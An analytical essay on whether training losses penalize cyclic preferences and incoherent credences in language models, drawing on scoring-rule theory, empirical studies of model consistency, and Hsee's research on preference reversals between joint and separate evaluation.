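An agent with cyclic preferences must make at least one wrong choice if its options are worth different amounts. Training can penalize that choice without sampling the others and without including a trader who exploits the cycle. The claim that a training loss penalizes inconsistent preferences only when their exploitation appears in training is therefore too strong. A loss penalizes errors relative to its target, and many inconsistencies include such an error. The claim still holds for inconsistencies in which no single answer is wrong relative to that target.

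### A cycle with a mistake in it

Suppose the training reward is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Each episode offers the model one pair of options, and the three pairs come up equally often. The model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Pair offered | Model's choice | Reward | Best possible reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B or C | B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or C | C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

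The model loses 2 on the choice between A and C, and nothing on the other two pairs, so its average shortfall is 2/3. Training only has to correct that one choice. Once the model chooses A over C, its choices fit a single ranking, even though no episode contained more than one choice.

The opposite cycle loses just as much reward. A model that chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C makes two mistakes that each lower its reward by 1. In both cycles the model picks each option once, so its average reward is 2, the same as if it tossed a coin for every choice.

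But some consistent models do worse. A model that ranks C above B and B above A gets every pair wrong and falls short by 4/3 on average. If training first corrects its largest mistake, the model chooses A over C but still chooses B over A and C over B, so its choices form a cycle. The correction halves the average shortfall but makes the model inconsistent. More training on the other two pairs would remove the cycle, but a run that stopped early could leave it in place.

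Even a mistake on a prompt that training does sample can last a long time, because the model has to try the better option before training can reward it. Suppose the model picks C over the better option, A, with probability 0.999, and each training step samples eight replies to the prompt. About 99% of the time, the model picks C in all eight. The eight rewards are then equal, so if the training method compares each reward with the group's average, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

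### Paying to swap between tied options

Now suppose A, B and C all earn a reward of 1, and the model still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every choice earns the best possible reward, so there is no mistake to correct. A, B and C are *reward-tied options*, meaning options that earn the same training reward.

Suppose each swap has a fee of 0.01, which developers subtract from the reward. In a one-step episode, the model holds A and can pay the fee to get C. Keeping A scores 1 and swapping scores 0.99, so training penalizes the swap immediately. Three swaps reduce the total reward by 0.03 whether they happen in three separate episodes or around the full loop in one episode, so completing the loop adds no further penalty.

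Training penalizes this money pump only if the reward counts the fee. If the reward leaves it out, swapping also scores 1, and the model can go round the loop any number of times without lowering its score, whether the swaps fall in one episode or in many.

Episode length matters more in cases like the taxi loop, where each ride looks worth its fare until someone considers the whole day. When the options are tied, even a single payment brings no gain in score.

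Training the model to refuse the fee may not change what it does when swaps are free. It may still take C over A, A over B, and B over C, because the reward is the same either way. Gustafsson holds that anyone with a strict preference would pay some amount to satisfy it. On that view, a model that refused every fee, however small, would no longer have cyclic preferences, and its choices among free swaps would only be an odd way of breaking ties. But a model trained on fees of 0.01 might still pay 0.0001, which would barely lower its score.

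### Two credences about the same weather

Training can penalize an agent's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain even if no bookmaker exploits them. The *Brier score* of a credence is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Total score if it rains | Total score if it stays dry |
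|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

No term in these sums compares the two credences, yet the coherent pair scores better whether or not it rains.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that this is true in general. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome. No coherent set can be beaten in this way. The theorem requires a continuous *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report their real credence. Someone whose real credence is 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and a slightly worse 0.2425 if they report 0.65. The negative logarithm used in text prediction is also proper. Under that rule, the incoherent pair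 scores 1.05 in rain and 1.90 in dry weather, against 1.02 and 1.83 for the coherent pair.

Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that the result also holds for continuous scores that aren't sums of separate terms, and proves it under a condition weaker than continuity. But the scoring rule must still be proper. If the score is the distance between the credence and the outcome, both pairs in the table score 0.8 in rain and 1.2 in dry weather, so coherence brings no advantage.

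Training doesn't necessarily move the credences to 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose it rains on a fraction r of days like this one, and the model gives credence p to rain and q to no rain. The expected total Brier score is

2r(1 − r) + (p − r)² + (q − (1 − r))²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and the model can't reduce it. The other two are zero only when p = r and q = 1 − r, which makes p + q = 1. If p + q differs from 1 by δ, the two squared errors add up to at least δ²/2. In the example δ is 0.2, so they add at least 0.02 to the loss, which equals the difference between the two rows of the table.

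A loss can make two answers agree without comparing them, as long as the same fact determines both. The model has a separate target for each question, and the targets are consistent because both depend on the same weather.

### One claim at two prices

Text prediction has no such guarantee, because the target is whatever an author wrote next, and authors disagree. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a case in which the best possible text predictor gives one claim two different probabilities. The paper is a single-author preprint without external peer review, but the proof of this result needs only Bayes' rule and subtraction.

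Suppose half of the documents in a training set assert that an herb cures headaches, and the other half deny it. Believers usually write informally and sceptics formally. A number ρ (rho) measures how closely style follows opinion, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. A believer writes informally with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and a sceptic writes formally with the same probability. If ρ is 0.4, that probability is 0.7, and 100 documents divide as follows.

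| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| The herb works | 35 | 15 |
| The herb doesn't work | 15 | 35 |

In an informal document, the best prediction is a 0.7 probability that the author will say the herb works, and in a formal one it is 0.3. For other values of ρ, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2.

A trader can treat these probabilities as prices for a share that pays $1 if the herb works. The trader asks formally and buys a share for $0.30, then asks informally and sells one for $0.70. The payouts cancel whether or not the herb works, so the trader keeps $0.40, or ρ dollars. The preprint gives ρ as the guaranteed profit, which is correct for buying one share and selling one. But that trade involves two shares, so the profit per unit of total stake is ρ/2, or 0.2. This is the figure that fits the preprint's own limit on stakes.

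Training on these documents would push a consistent model towards inconsistency. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would have an average loss of 0.693, while one that answers 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other gets 0.611. Collecting more documents of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because 0.7 and 0.3 already give the lowest average loss.

This doesn't contradict Predd and colleagues' theorem, because the two predictions concern different events. One is what an informal author will write and the other is what a formal author will write, so both can be right. The model is also coherent within each style. In an informal document, for example, it gives 0.7 to the claim and 0.3 to its denial. The predictions conflict only if a user treats them as credences about the herb.

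Dragonevskiy accepts that a text predictor has good reason to take style into account. But a person asking a chatbot about the herb can choose either style, and that choice is no evidence about whether the herb works. The problem is that the model is trained to imitate authors but is later used as a source of advice.

The preprint correctly attributes the inconsistency to a loss that never scores one proposition across two contexts, but it goes too far in concluding that only a term joining the contexts can remove it. The Brier score for rain had no joint term either, yet the answers that scored best were coherent. If developers scored the model's answers in both styles against whether the herb really works, the best answers would also agree. Developers would need to know the facts and train the model successfully in both styles. Getting the answers to agree may also be harder than it sounds,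 since in the preprint's experiments a Brier term on single answers reduced contradictions between claims and their negations but not between question formats.

### Training a forecaster on one question at a time

An experiment by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, gives some idea of how much consistency a model can gain from training on single answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, to forecast world events. Most of the training data was about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news articles, one per article. A typical question was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

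For each news question, the model gave one answer and its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. An answer given with confidence 0.6 would earn 1.84 if it was right and −0.36 if it was wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the reward was the negative Brier score. The model tried each question eight times, and the method compared each attempt's reward only with the average for that question.

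The researchers tested whether the model had become more consistent using checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). These checks measure how badly a model's credences conflict when it answers logically related questions separately. The questions concern events up to 2028, so most of the answers can't be graded yet, but they can already be checked for consistency.

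Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric imagines a market that starts with the model's credences as its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For a question and its opposite, with credences p and q, it has an exact formula:

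V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The rain credences of 0.7 and 0.5 give V ≈ 0.043, a profit the trader can guarantee by moving the prices to about 0.604 and 0.396. Because this profit is a difference between logarithms, it is also the amount by which the new, coherent pair reduces logarithmic loss, whether or not it rains. For such a pair of questions, the metric therefore measures the guaranteed reduction in training loss that the model could achieve by becoming coherent.

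Before training, Qwen3-8B's average violation on opposite questions was also 0.043. The table shows five of the ten checks and the average of all ten.

| What the check requires | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same credence | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| If P implies Q, then P gets no more credence than Q | 0.010 | 0.003 |
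| The credence in "P and Q" fits those in P and in Q | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| The credence in P times that in Q given P equals that in "P and Q" | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average arbitrage violation fell by 15%, and nine of the ten checks improved. A second measure, based on how far the answers differ from what random sampling would produce, fell by only 4%. Chandak and colleagues claim reductions of 44% and 19% in their main text, but their detailed results don't support those figures.

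Andrews cites the experiment because training reduced arbitrage violations without targeting them. The test questions were new, so the model wasn't simply correcting answers it had practised. It apparently learned something about forecasting that made its answers to related questions more consistent. Believers in general consistency would predict this, but a 15% improvement leaves most of the inconsistency in place, and the comparison covers only one model before and after training.

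The result for opposite questions is harder to explain. Their average violation rose by 46%, to about the level that credences of 0.74 and 0.5 would give. One possible reason is that in most of the training, the model was asked how confident it was in its best guess and never how likely that guess was to be wrong. If a model gets better at answering one kind of question while its answers to the opposite kind stay the same, the two sets of answers can become less consistent.

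Paleka and colleagues' results suggest that consistency on opposite questions is an unreliable guide to accuracy. They compared the violations of several forecasting systems with the systems' Brier scores. On questions from prediction markets, systems that were less consistent about opposites tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.60. On questions written from news articles, the less consistent systems tended to forecast slightly better, with a correlation of −0.36. Violations averaged over all the checks tracked accuracy more reliably, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass some checks by answering 50% to everything, because its credences in opposites then add up to 1 and it gives every rewording the same answer.

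Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a similar side effect in ordinary question answering. They gave a model 1 for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. They proved that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and accurately states the probability that it is. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the model trained with this reward, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. They also asked each question several times, and the model trained with the Brier score was less often highly confident in two contradictory answers. Each reward scored only one attempt, so this improvement in consistency also came from correcting single answers.

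### Inconsistencies with no error to correct

Ties are common because many training scores are coarse. For example, every program that passes its automatic tests may get the same reward. A coding model could prefer a short program to a long one, the long one to a heavily commented one, and the commented one to the short one. If all three pass, such a reward does not penalize any of these choices.

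A model can also have perfect training scores and still contradict itself in a context that training never sampled. If the rewards for A, B and C are again 3, 2 and 1, but training offers only A or B, and B or C, a model that chooses A and then B gets the best possible score on both pairs. Those scores don't determine its choice between A and C. If it works out a value for each option and picks the higher one, it will choose A. If it has learned a separate answer for each prompt, it may choose C, and no sampled episode would reveal the cycle. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, so training can easily miss most of them.

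When the training targets conflict, as in the documents about the herb, a model can match them perfectly and still contradict itself. Human ratings can create the same problem if raters favour different answers depending on how the options are presented. Fitting the model more closely to such targets preserves the inconsistency and may create it.

Finally, an error can be real but too small to have much effect on the loss. The minimum Brier penalty for two opposite credences is δ²/2, while the trader's guaranteed profit per unit of total stake is δ/2. If the credences add up to 1.02 instead of 1.2, the inconsistency is ten times smaller. The trader's profit also falls by a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, but the minimum penalty falls by a factor of a hundred, from 0.02 to 0.0002.

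Noise in training can also hide a correction this small. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5 and the model's credence is 0.51. The gradient of its Brier score with respect to that credence is 1.02 on a dry day and −0.98 on a wet one. These average to a push of only 0.02 toward the true chance, and the standard error of that average is just as large even after about 2,500 days.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar contrast when they asked 15 language models for the probabilities of various stock returns. The profit that a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while the models' average Brier scores differed by less than 0.02, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, so the Brier score did carry some information about consistency.

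## How consistent the choices of current language models are

If training corrects only the errors it scores, a language model should answer consistently within familiar formats, where training has corrected many single answers, and less consistently between formats if training never scored its answers in one against its answers in the other. If training produces consistency in general, the format should matter little and stronger models should be more consistent. Researchers have tested a few dozen models, and the results don't fit either prediction neatly.

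### Goldstein's argument that cycles are unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences, however much training they get. If he were right, there would be less to measure. His reason is that a language model picks the answer most likely to come next, which is different from picking the option it values most. Suppose its answers reflect uncertainty among four rankings of A, B and C.

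| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The company board described earlier has the same problem, but with members where the model has rankings. If the model instead draws each answer at random from these probabilities, its three answers form a cycle 28% of the time.

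The example works, but it doesn't show that cycles are inevitable. If one ranking had more than half the probability, the most likely answer would follow that ranking on every pair. Goldstein expects models to keep spreading probability over several possible next words, and they generally do, but a model can spread probability over many phrasings of a reply and still put nearly all of it on replies that pick the same option.

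His explanation also has a testable limit. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if the choices come from a mixture of rankings, their three probabilities add up to at most 2. If a model makes all three choices with probabilities above two-thirds, its choices can't come from such a mixture.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about credences. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model always gives the estimate it rates most likely. It might then put A at 30%, B at 40% and "A or B" at 30%. If it trades bets that pay $100 at those prices, it pays $70 for the first two and receives $30 for the third, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the possible estimates and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up. A Brier score rewards reporting that average, so training on single forecasts can correct this error.

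All of this applies to questions in separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, because its earlier answers are in its context. After choosing A over B and B over C, it could use those answers to avoid choosing C over A, which would complete a cycle.

### Choices between portfolios

The closest test for cycles is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026). Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. They asked each question in a new session and required the model to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

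Buchanan and Foster checked whether models that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7% of cases, and the other eleven models did so in at least 95.7%, including four that always did. Making the last choice at random would give 50%. For the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, a formula (expected return minus a penalty for risk) explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one portfolio to another.

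This is good evidence that models can be consistent across contexts. Training is unlikely to have scored these particular choices together, so the models probably apply much the same rule to every pair, as people who expect general consistency would predict. But the task is unusually easy to do consistently, because every prompt includes the only two numbers that matter.

The same models did badly when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster scored them from 1, for an even split between the labels A and B, down to 0, for always picking the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Identical portfolios are an extreme case of options with equal reward, so picking the first one loses no reward, but the same bias could also affect choices between portfolios that the model values almost equally. Buchanan and Foster removed the bias by presenting each pair in both orders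 and averaging the results before they looked for cycles. A trader who controls the order of the options might therefore find more cycles than they report.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. The models scored between 0.122 and 0.920 on a scale where 1 means no change. A fifteenfold change in the odds would produce the lowest score, and a change of about 17% would produce the highest. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference was much more stable than its strength, so a trader couldn't necessarily profit from these changes.

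### Choices without numbers

Models choose less consistently when they have to compare unlike things. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of statements about the state of the world. The choices were largely transitive, a utility function could represent them, and larger models were more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues asked whether such preferences would extend to new cases.

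They took 100 of the statements and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. They then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better step over a given outside statement at least as often as it chooses a worse step. If it doesn't, its preferences may form a cycle spread over three prompts, in which it prefers A to B, B to an improved version of A, and the improved version to A.

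When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. When they compared the steps with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversal. This share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across individual models.

These percentages make the models look more erratic than they are, because a single reversal in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of them went the right way. A model's position on the ladder also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. So Mazeika and colleagues could fit a utility function to most choices even though Ajayi and colleagues found many local reversals.

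The test is also too lenient on a model that rejects all seven versions of a statement. Such a model passes because its rate of choosing them never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed little from step to step, and only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any model. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) is similarly hard to interpret. It gave eight models six kinds of trade-off and found that the intensity of the scenario significantly affected the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations. Choices in the other 25 aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a model that always takes the option with the most points has a stable preference.

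Ajayi and colleagues also report that models usually chose the same way in nearly all 20 trials. But they ran the models at temperature 0, which selects the most likely answer every time, so a model can choose an answer in every trial even if its probability is only 0.6. The results therefore don't rule out Goldstein's explanation, even though it can't account for a cycle of three confident choices. Testing his explanation requires the probabilities behind the answers.

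### Size and reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives the share of sequences with no reversal.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
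| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 was less consistent than the smaller Mini in both columns, which is some evidence against the claim that consistency grows with scale. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models. Some of the gain may come from the leniency of the test, because a model that responds less to improvements has fewer chances to respond in the wrong direction. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning also reduced the share of sequences with a significant upward trend, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano.

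Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used different tests and also found that reasoning helps models satisfy the axioms of rational choice more often. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, and raised p from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A model should switch between the two options only once. They also tested independence, the axiom that people violate in Allais's puzzle.

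However, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximize money in both of these tests. Each question then has a correct answer that the model can calculate, and a model that calculates them all correctly will pass. Training that rewards correct arithmetic could produce this improvement without comparing two choices. Their transitivity tests are more informative about preferences because some did not specify a goal. In one, the model had to compare telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent with the same result.

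Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the remaining inconsistency comes from disagreement in the training text. Without reasoning, models passed 38% of the time on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species, where people disagree less. This resembles the herb example, in which a model learned contradictory answers from authors who contradicted one another. But the evidence is limited because the study had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

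### The same claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy measured consistency within and between question formats in four small models. The main formats were yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Each profit in the table is the amount a trader could guarantee per unit of total stake.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit within a format | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
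| Mean profit between the two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Claims with a between-format profit above 0.25 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy wrote down a rule to abandon the project if the median within formats was below 0.05 for every model. The median was below 0.05 for every model, so by that rule inconsistency within formats was negligible. The rule was recorded in the author's dated files, not in a public registry. Dragonevskiy compared answers between formats afterwards to try to explain the result, so that comparison is exploratory. The profit is half the difference between the two credences, so the smallest model's answers differed by about 30 percentage points on average when the format changed.

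The first row of the table gives medians and the second gives means, and a few very inconsistent answers can raise a mean while leaving the median near zero. The gap between the rows is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that training never compares formats. The within-format median also does not show a large problem with negation. For the 1.5B model in Russian, the median profit from betting on a claim and its opposite was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5. The two credences must have added up to about 1.94 or about 0.06 instead of 1.

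A model that confidently says "yes" to everything would produce this pattern. It gives the same answer to every rewording and accepts "P and Q" along with P and Q, so it fails only when asked about the opposite claim. According to the preprint, the 7B model is close to maximally confident on most items, which makes it look coherent on many of the checks. Its near-zero median is therefore weak evidence that larger models have better-organized beliefs.

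Consistency also seems to depend on what the model knows. On bets combining claims with their negations or paraphrases, the 7B model's median violation was zero for questions about capital cities and about who is older, but 0.43 for questions about which mountain is higher and 0.48 for questions about which river is longer. A model that knows the capital of France will give consistent answers in any format because they are all correct. This explanation fits the account in which training corrects one answer at a time, and it doesn't require a general drive towards consistency or a score that compares formats.

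Some of the difference between formats may also come from how Dragonevskiy measured it. Dragonevskiy read each credence from the first token of the answer, and discarded one run because a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. The later comparison left out a third format, in which the model picked a numbered option, because answers in that format barely correlated with those in the other two.

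The order of the options can also have a large effect. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measured how far a model's credences in an event and its opposite were from adding up to 1. In one setup the average discrepancy was 0.80, but swapping the order of "no" and "yes", along with their answer codes, reduced it to 0.44. A model that ran on a remote server also sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same question. Only 745 of 1,000 repeated pairs agreed to within 0.02.

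Facts can't explain every difference between formats, because some questions have no correct answer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user, such as a wait. Prompts in other languages nearly always produced higher amounts than English prompts, in some cases up to 100 times as high. French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher amounts than English ones. Living costs don't follow that pattern, so they don't explain the differences even if the language is evidence of where the user lives. Raters would normally see only one version of such a question, so neither answer might look wrong to them.

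### A test that could separate the explanations

A better test would first have to separate lasting disagreement from noise. *Latent Coherence* (2026) does this for the law of total probability, which says that the chance of X must equal the chance of X with Y plus the chance of X without Y. The method asks for the relevant probabilities in three wordings and calculates the discrepancy for each:

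r_ik = μ_i + e_ik

r_ik is the discrepancy for item i in wording k, μ_i is the part that persists across wordings, and e_ik is noise. Discrepancies of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 average to zero and look like noise, while a discrepancy of 0.2 in all three wordings is a stable inconsistency. Averaging three wordings reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/3. The method therefore squares each item's average, takes the mean over all items and subtracts σ²/3, so a noisy but coherent model scores about zero.

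Developers could use their training records to apply the same idea to formats in a frontier model. They would choose pairs of formats that are equally common in training but differ in whether a single training score ever depended on both. For example, a long task might require the model to read a price in a table and use it in an email, while tables and poems might never occur in the same episode. They would then pose the same trade-offs in both formats of each pair, with several wordings, both orders of the options and exact repeats, and record the probability of each answer.

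If inconsistencies disappear only when one score covers both choices, the lasting disagreement should be smaller for tables and emails, which shared a score, than for tables and poems, which did not. If training produces general consistency, the disagreement should be small for both pairs and smaller in stronger models. If training mostly corrects single answers, the model should be consistent on factual questions it gets right and inconsistent on trade-offs with no correct answer, regardless of which formats shared a score. Asking questions about opposites would show whether a model says "yes" to everything.

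Formats that occur together may also resemble each other in other ways. A smaller training run that paired formats at random would help separate the effect of occurring together from the effect of those similarities. The developers could also offer the model a series of real trades, each with a small fee, once in separate conversations and once in a single conversation. If the model paid to trade its way back to what it started with only when the offers came in separate conversations, that would fit Goldstein's account of coherence within a conversation. The fees would also show how much money the model's inconsistency can cost it.

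## When the human feedback is itself inconsistent: joint and separate evaluation

In the weather example, the training targets agreed because the same rain settled both questions. Much of a chatbot's later training has no such fact to keep the targets consistent. The targets are people's judgments of the model's answers, called *labels*. If people favour A over B when they judge in one way and B over A in another, the labels conflict, and a model scores best by reproducing the conflict, as it did with the documents about the herb.

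Random contradictions among thousands of raters average out. But psychologists have found that some changes in presentation push people's average judgment in a predictable direction, and collecting more judgments doesn't remove that push.

### Two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, the psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, which is *joint evaluation*. The others saw only one, which is *separate evaluation*.

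In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee repeated the comparison with pairs in which one option was plainly better. One ice cream vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another piled 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. One dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and another had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. The table gives the average price people offered, with the dictionary prices as reported in Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*.

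| Option | Price when seen alone | Price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Ice cream, 8 oz, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Ice cream, 7 oz, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

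The order reverses in all three pairs. For the dictionaries, the $4 gap in separate evaluation could have been due to chance, but the change between separate and joint evaluation was far too large for that.

Each student answered in only one mode, so nobody contradicted themselves. Hsee points out that the people who paid more for 7 ounces of ice cream didn't knowingly prefer less, since they never saw the larger serving. The contradiction is between group averages, but a model trained on both groups' answers would learn those averages.

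### What is hard to judge alone

Hsee explains the reversal by how much people know about each attribute of an option. A student who sees only a dictionary with 20,000 entries doesn't know whether that is a lot, but does know that a torn cover is bad. In separate evaluation, the price students offer therefore depends mostly on the cover. When the two dictionaries are side by side, students can see that one has twice as many entries, so the number of entries starts to affect the price. The comparison adds little to what they already knew about the cover. If they care enough about entries, they now offer more for the dictionary with the torn cover.

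Under this *evaluability hypothesis*, an attribute that is hard to judge alone has more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. The hypothesis also predicts that if preferences reverse, people who judge the options separately will shift towards the one that is better on the easy attribute.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested the first step of the explanation with only one attribute. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score and one of three amounts of information about the exam.

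| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students knew neither the average score nor the range, they gave the best and worst scores nearly the same rating. When they knew the average, they distinguished good scores from bad ones, and when they knew the range, their ratings reflected every difference between scores.

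If the explanation is right, giving people the range should also stop a reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD changers. One had better sound, with "total harmonic distortion" of 0.003%, and held 5 discs. The other had distortion of 0.01% and held 20. The distortion figures meant little to most students. Students who saw only one changer offered an average of $212 for the one with better sound and $256 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered $228 and $204. Hsee told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market. They offered more for the better sound whether they saw the changers separately ($222 to $177) or side by side ($222 to $186). This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because only the students' knowledge changed.

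### Replications, and what people really want

Evaluability may not explain every case. In an earlier experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Bazerman later suggested that comparison makes people give more weight to what they think they *should* consider, here the larger payment, and less to what they *want*, here equal treatment. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain conflicts between money and fairness, but object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute is the "should" and which is the "want", and that the theory doesn't explain why information about distortion would stop a reversal.

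Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the 1998 experiments in a preregistered study of 403 people. The experiment with no joint condition asked people to rate a friend's generosity. In the original, people rated the giver of a $45 scarf, expensive for a scarf, as more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, cheap for a coat. The table gives each effect size in standard deviations.

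| | Lesser option favoured alone: original | Replication | Better option favoured side by side: original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | | |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result replicated in all three experiments, but the obvious one was weaker, and for dinnerware it was close to zero. In the 2025 conference talk *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a member of the team suggested that the supposed mechanism may therefore be wrong. People may simply dislike a set with broken pieces, even when they can see that it contains more good ones. That would weaken the case for evaluability in the dinnerware experiment but not in the CD changer one. The judgments would still be inconsistent, since people would strongly favour the smaller set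 when judging the sets separately and hardly at all when judging them together.

Hsee thinks that whether joint or separate evaluation is better depends on the purpose. Joint evaluation gives people more information, and they are better at finding the option with more objective value when they compare options side by side. But people usually experience what they chose without the alternative beside it. In his example, a novelist writes two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both. The critic may recommend one even though the other would have pleased readers more, because each reader will see only one version.

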